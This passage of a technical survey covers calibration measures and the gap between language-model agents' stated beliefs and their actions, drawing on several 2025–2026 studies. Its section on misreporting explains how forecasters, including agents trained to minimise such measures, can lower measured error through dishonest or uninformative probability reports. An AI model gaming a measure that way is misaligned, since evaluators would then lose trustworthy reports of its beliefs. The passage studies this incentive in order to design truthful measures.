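Like exact ECE, CDL can be overestimated when data are limited. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states 1,000 different probabilities, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a user bets on the more likely outcome each time. The user wins about 75% of the bets. If each stated probability can be corrected separately, the correction can replace every one with the outcome that followed, and a user who relies on the corrected probabilities wins every bet. The measured loss is about 0.25, although the true loss is zero. More data does not help if the probabilities still never repeat.

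*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, November 2025) shows that whether the loss can be tested depends on the *VC dimension*, d, of the family of allowed corrections. For a task with two actions, d is the largest number of stated probabilities that the corrections can divide between the actions in every possible way. About d/ε² cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to tell a loss above some level from one at least ε below it. At least about √d cases are necessary, even to distinguish perfectly calibrated agents from those with a loss above 1/8.

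The most natural restriction allows only corrections that never reverse the order of two probabilities. In a task with two actions, such a correction can only move the threshold for acting. A record of 1,000 different probabilities allows 1,001 positions for the threshold, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose an action separately for each probability. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold makes a user act at 0.4 but not at 0.6. Corrections that may cross each threshold a limited number of times are also testable.

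Limiting corrections to gradual changes does not make testing feasible, even though the same limit on the critic's weights makes smooth calibration error easy to estimate. A correction can stay very close to the threshold and still cross it between any two neighbouring probabilities, and each crossing switches the action. It can therefore fit any sequence of outcomes, so no finite number of cases is enough. Testing becomes feasible if the payoffs also change only gradually with the stated probability.

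Preserving the order of the probabilities limits how much a correction can help when the agent has the order wrong. The Tiger agent that confuses left with right would win 15% of bets on the tiger's position after one sound. Swapping its probabilities would raise this to 85%, but a correction that preserves their order can do no better than always betting on the same side, which wins 50%. The measured loss is therefore 0.35 instead of 0.70.

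For corrections that preserve order, the largest loss is at most twice the cutoff calibration error, as Rossellini and colleagues had already proved. The card game has a cutoff error of 0.03, so users who can only move their thresholds lose at most 0.06. Gopalan and colleagues added a lower limit on the largest loss, proportional to the square of the cutoff error.

They also gave a new guarantee for *isotonic regression*, a common recalibration method that merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are out of order. In the card game, the observed frequencies in order of stated probability are 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.75. The last two are out of order, so the method merges them and replaces both 0.75 and 0.90 with 0.825. With enough data, this correction does almost as well in every bounded task as the best order-preserving correction chosen for that task, so the evaluator does not need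 to know the task in advance.

### When misreporting lowers the error

Most calibration measures give an agent a reason to misreport its beliefs, whereas proper scores do not. A measure is *truthful* if its expected value is lowest when the agent reports the true probabilities.

ECE fails this test in an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025). Suppose the true probabilities of 100 independent events are spread randomly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports 100 different numbers, so each forms a group of one, and the forecaster's ECE averages 0.48. A forecaster that always reports 0.5 has an average ECE of 0.04. Binning reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The calibrated agent described earlier, with 50 beliefs spread over ten bins, typically has an ECE of 0.14, but it could lower that to about 0.05 by always reporting 0.5.

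Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, for ECE, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration, replacing every prediction with the forecaster's average prediction never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. An agent trained or selected to minimise one of these measures is therefore under pressure to discard information about individual cases.

A forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next prediction can also offset earlier errors with dishonest later predictions. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster that faces a block of fair coin flips, then a block of events that never happen, then a block of events that always happen. Suppose each block has 100 events and 56 of the flips come up heads. Honest predictions of 0.5, 0 and 1 give an ECE of 0.02. If the forecaster instead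 predicts 0.5 for 12 of the events it knows will not happen, then 56 of the 112 events it gave 0.5 happen, and its ECE is zero. Distance from calibration has the same weakness. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes a case in which an honest forecaster's total distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of events, while a strategic forecaster's grows far more slowly.

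Hartline and colleagues found the first perfectly truthful measure for forecasts made before any outcomes are known. Their *averaged two-bin error* splits the forecasts into two groups at a cutoff between 0 and 1. It totals the errors (stated probability minus outcome) in each group, adds the squares of the two totals, and divides by n², where n is the number of forecasts. It then averages this value over all cutoffs.

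Dividing by n² makes the measure truthful. In the usual squared calibration error, chance adds about p(1 − p)/n for each bin in use, where p is an event's true probability, so a forecaster can reduce the error by using fewer bins. In the new measure, each event adds p(1 − p)/n² whichever bin it falls in, so the forecaster cannot change that amount by reporting differently. The rest of the expected error depends on the gaps between stated and true probabilities, and is zero for honest reports.

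The measure removes the penalty for honest reports but rewards them only slightly. In the example with 100 events, honest reports have an average error of 0.0024, while always reporting 0.5, which is almost calibrated, gives 0.0025.

Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no measure for sequential forecasts can be perfectly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. Some unlikely run of outcomes always makes an honest record look so bad that the forecaster can expect a better score by forecasting dishonestly from then on. Their own measure reduces this incentive by subtracting an allowance for chance from an existing calibration error and adding a little squared error, which is a proper score. The honest forecaster's expected error then exceeds the lowest achievable one by a proportion that shrinks almost exponentially as the number of events grows.

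Measures that protect decision makers can also reward misreporting, because a tiny change in a probability can switch an action. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that U-calibration rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. They also prove that any measure that limits users' regret and gives calibrated forecasts a low error must sometimes strongly reward misreporting. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects each event's true probability, because a forecaster then cannot count on probabilities falling exactly where a small misreport would lower the measured error. Under that assumption, Qiao and Zhao construct a measure that limits regret and keeps an honest forecaster's error within a modest factor of the lowest achievable, plus a small additive term.

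## Why calibrated beliefs can still lead to poor decisions

An agent with perfectly calibrated beliefs can still make poor decisions for three reasons. Its beliefs may carry too little information to act on. It may choose the wrong action given what it believes, for example by acting when it should first gather more evidence. Or its actions may have little to do with the beliefs it states.

### Beliefs that carry too little information

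The Tiger agent that always assigns 0.5 to each door is calibrated but never has a reason to open one. Chattopadhayay and Halder produced such an agent in September 2026. Their Belief-State Engine runs an exact Bayes filter outside the language model and shows the model only the resulting belief. When they switched off the filter's correction step, the belief stayed at 0.5 whatever the sounds were. GPT-4o kept listening until the 20-step limit in 23 of 25 runs and found the reward in only one, with an average return of −16.08.

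Listening is the right choice at a belief of 0.5, so better planning would hardly have helped. The problem was the belief itself, as its resolution of zero shows.

### The wrong action at a correct belief

Suppose an agent has heard one sound from the left and correctly gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. Opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. Now suppose the agent has two actions left and the run ends when it opens a door. If it pays 1 to listen again, the new sound agrees with the old one 74.5% of the time. The belief then rises to 0.97, where opening the door is worth about +6.7. Otherwise the belief returns to 0.5, and the best remaining action is to listen once more. Listening now is therefore worth

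−1 + 0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (−1) ≈ +3.7

An agent that opens the door immediately gives up about 10 points on average, even though its belief is exactly right and it picks the better door. No test of the belief alone can detect this mistake.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's main experiment compared three GPT-4o agents in 40 runs, with the same tiger positions and sounds for each agent. The reactive agent received only the latest sound, the text tracker kept a written summary of its belief, and the third agent received the exact posterior. All three received one sound before their first choice.

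| | Reactive | Text tracker | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it found the reward | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average return | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| 95% interval for the return | −25.75 to 1.75 | −25.75 to 1.75 | −4.41 to 8.24 |
| Average times it listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Brier score | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.234 |

The reactive agent and the text tracker made the mistake described above in every run by opening a door immediately. The agent with the exact posterior usually listened first, which probably explains its better results.

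The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper states that the interval for the exact-posterior agent excludes zero, but the interval includes it. A test that ignores the pairing of the runs gives a two-sided p-value of about 9% for the difference between 32 and 38 successes. When Chattopadhayay and Halder repeated the setup for 25 runs, the agent succeeded in 21 and averaged a return of −9.23. An agent that always waited for a belief of 0.97 would have less than a 1% chance of failing four or more times in 25 runs, so GPT-4o probably opened a door too early in some of these runs, even with the exact posterior in its prompt.

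The Brier scores say little about the agents' own beliefs. The reactive agent had no belief to report, and its score is exactly what a constant belief of 0.85 earns if it is right in 32 of 40 runs:

0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 1.445 = 0.325

The software apparently scored the filter's belief after one sound. That belief should be right in 34 of 40 runs, which would give an average score of 0.255. The actual score was 0.325 because of bad luck, which also explains why the reactive agent's return was −12.00 rather than −6.5.

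The text tracker scored 0.500, the same as a uniform belief would. The experiment's protocol also records a uniform belief whenever the software cannot read probabilities in the tracker's summary. Unreadable summaries are the more likely explanation, because an agent that really held a uniform belief would have had no reason to open a door. The exact-posterior agent has the lowest score at least partly because it heard more sounds.

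The exact posterior gave no advantage in a larger task, where the agents attacked a simulated network of six machines. Each machine was either vulnerable or hardened, so there were 64 possible hidden states.

| | Reactive | Text tracker | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.908 |
| Average return | −5.40 | 7.87 | −2.80 |
| 95% interval for the return | −17.4 to 7.0 | −5.2 to 21.1 | −16.0 to 10.7 |

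The intervals overlap so much that the order of the returns means little. A second run of the exact-posterior setup averaged 6.10, a change from the first run nearly as large as the setup's gap from the text tracker. The Brier scores are also less surprising than they look, because an exact posterior has the best expected score only among beliefs based on the same observations, and here each agent chose which machines to scan.

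### Actions that do not follow the stated belief

In Regent Chess, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's captures were almost unrelated to the squares it gave as possible locations of the Regent. Other studies have looked for the same mismatch in different settings.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events and then had them bet up to $100 at a prediction market's odds. If the market's odds imply a 25% chance of an event and the bettor believes the chance is 50%, staking the full $100 on the event maximises average winnings, while staking $33 maximises the average logarithm of the bettor's wealth. Most of the models could bet this way on a fair coin.

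On real forecasting questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The betting prompt included the market's probability, which the belief question had left out, so a model's belief could have changed between the two prompts. But a belief that moved only partway towards the market's probability would still favour the same side and justify a smaller bet on it. Random variation could explain some of the reversals where the belief and the market's probability were close.

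Pal and colleagues also tested whether models looked up answers they were unsure of and defended answers they were sure of. Averaged over all the experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and how consistently it did this was only 0.17. This figure is very imprecise because it is based on seven models, but it gives no reason to expect that a well-calibrated model will act on its beliefs.

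Agents can also gather information for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning relevant text. The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents then answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point, but when forced to answer, it got 114 right.

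The agents also stated their chances of success if they answered immediately and if they continued. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5 7B at 267 of 2,443. The basic prompt did not mention that the number of actions was limited or that a missing answer counted as wrong, so some of the searching may have been reasonable. Adding both facts to the prompt made the smaller models answer more often, but mostly on their last permitted action. Software that required an answer after five useless results raised Haiku's average success rate from 50% to 60%.

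These comparisons require knowing which action is best for a given belief. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with a test that works whatever the agent's preferences are. Suppose a model gives a group of patients the same 30% probability of heart disease. If it acts on that number alone, it should diagnose the disease equally often in patients who have it and patients who do not. If it diagnoses the sick ones more often, its choices reflect information missing from its stated probability.

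The experiments asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations, using GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical datasets. All 16 combinations failed the test. Recalibrating the stated probabilities made no difference, as expected, because this only relabels the reports without adding information. However, the failures were often mild. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's action by 0% to 23%. In 15 of the 16 combinations, a higher stated probability never made a model significantly less likely to choose "yes" over "no".

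Noise in the reported probabilities could explain part of the failure. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model's diagnosis reflects its average estimate for a patient, the diagnosis will contain information missing from any single report. Failing the test therefore shows that one report is an incomplete guide to the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model ignores its beliefs.

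Kingston and colleagues checked how often each model's action was a best response to the belief it had stated. The shares were 39–53%, compared with 36–38% for random actions. Many of the models' actions did not depend on the state of the game. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where good play requires varying the action, the model always chose the same action when it had the same legal actions. In combinations where the action usually did depend on the state of the game, the share of best responses was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but 4 points below chance for OLMo. Some of the mismatch between beliefs and actions may come from the differences described earlier between the belief and action prompts.

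*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) varied the evidence given to twelve models and compared the effects on their beliefs and actions. The models had to predict whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, search for more information, or decline because nobody could know. They made a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a panel of market indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

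The panel's appearance seems to have mattered more than its content. In a related experiment, models answered 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 36.8% with a panel whose numbers were all invented, and 24.5% with a shorter real panel. The increase came mainly from three Claude models. All twelve models answered almost perfectly when the questions could be answered from the panel, so they had not simply misread it.

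It is less clear that these answers were bad decisions. The prompt set no payoffs and invited a probability, so an answer of "52%" did not contradict the model's belief. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Despite the paper's title, the stated probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Events given a 55–65% chance happened 35% of the time. The study shows that evidence can change what a model does while hardly changing its stated belief, but it is not an example of calibrated beliefs leading to poor decisions.

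### Whether the stated belief drives the choice

All these mismatches could also arise because the stated probability is not the belief the model acts on. Pal and colleagues find this explanation convincing. They measured confidence in three ways and scored, from −1 to 1, how consistently the models acted on it.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Consistency with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.47 |
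| Stated in words | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The models' stated confidence and the agreement among their repeated answers were about equally well calibrated, but their actions matched the agreement much better. Pal and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods of measuring confidence by consistency as well as calibration. Using trained probes, Sobotka and colleagues similarly found that a model's activations often contained more accurate information than its reports. A model may also have no single confidence that it uses for every purpose.

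The explanation makes little difference to someone who uses stated probabilities to predict what an agent will do, because the probabilities are a poor guide either way. But it matters to a developer, who must decide whether to improve how the agent reports its beliefs or how it chooses its actions. The Belief-State Engine suggests a way to tell which needs improvement. If the model sees only a correct belief and the rules of the task, it has no other evidence about the hidden state, so poor choices point to a problem in how it chooses.

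### What to report beside calibration

Resolution shows whether the beliefs distinguish between cases, and realised payoff shows how well the agent actually did. To find out why it did badly, an evaluator also needs its *regret* against the best action for its stated belief:

regret = maxₐ′ U(a′, b) − U(a, b)

Here b is the stated belief, a is the action the agent took, and U(a, b) is the expected total payoff of taking a at belief b and choosing well afterwards. When the agent acts too soon, part of this regret is the *value of information forgone*, which is the expected payoff of gathering more evidence minus the expected payoff of the best immediate action.

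The table applies these measures to four agents that have heard one sound in the Tiger problem and have two actions left. All four are perfectly calibrated. For each agent, the last two columns add up to the regret.

| Agent | Resolution | Average payoff | Regret from choosing the wrong door | Value of information forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the exact posterior, opens a door only at 0.97 | 0.1225 | +3.7 | 0 | 0 |
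| States the exact posterior, opens the better door immediately | 0.1225 | −6.5 | 0 | 10.2 |
| States the exact posterior, opens a door chosen by coin flip | 0.1225 | −45 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| Always states 0.5, listens twice | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that always states 0.5 has no regret, because listening is the best action at that belief, so its problem shows up only in its resolution. The agent that immediately opens the better door has good beliefs and loses only because it doesn't listen first. The agent that flips a coin ignores its belief.

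Regret is much less affected by luck than realised payoff is. Opening a door pays either +10 or −100, so at a belief of 0.85 the average payoff over 40 runs has a margin of error of about ±12. The expected payoff, which regret is calculated from, is −6.5 in every run. But regret cannot replace realised payoff, because an agent that acts perfectly on a wrong belief, such as the Tiger agent that overestimates how accurately it hears, has zero regret however much it loses.

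Kingston and colleagues' results show why evaluators should report regret next to the regret of an agent that acts at random. The value of information forgone is harder to calculate, because the evaluator must know how likely each new observation is in each state. When those probabilities are unknown, the value of learning the true state for certain is an upper limit. At a belief of 0.85, an agent that knew where the tiger was would gain 10 points instead of losing 6.5, so no further evidence could be worth more than 16.5 points.

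In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar split for gpt-oss-20b, an open model that had to find a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They measured how far the chosen action fell short of the best one for each possible state, then divided the total shortfall into regret given the model's belief and the value of knowing the state.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
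|---|---|---|
| Regret given the belief | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total | 0.700 | 0.670 |

The total hardly changed, but the split suggests that reasoning made the model's actions fit its beliefs better while the beliefs became less certain. Both parts depend on rough estimates. Okcu and colleagues used probes to read the beliefs from the model's activations, and the probes identified the model's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. The model could see the whole grid, so the uncertainty may come from the probes' readings rather than the model's beliefs. They also inferred the payoffs from the model's own choices. The inferred payoffs predicted new choices among four actions 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, so regret may have fallen partly because the payoff estimates fitted the later choices better. In a task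 with known payoffs and stated beliefs, an evaluator can calculate regret without estimating either.
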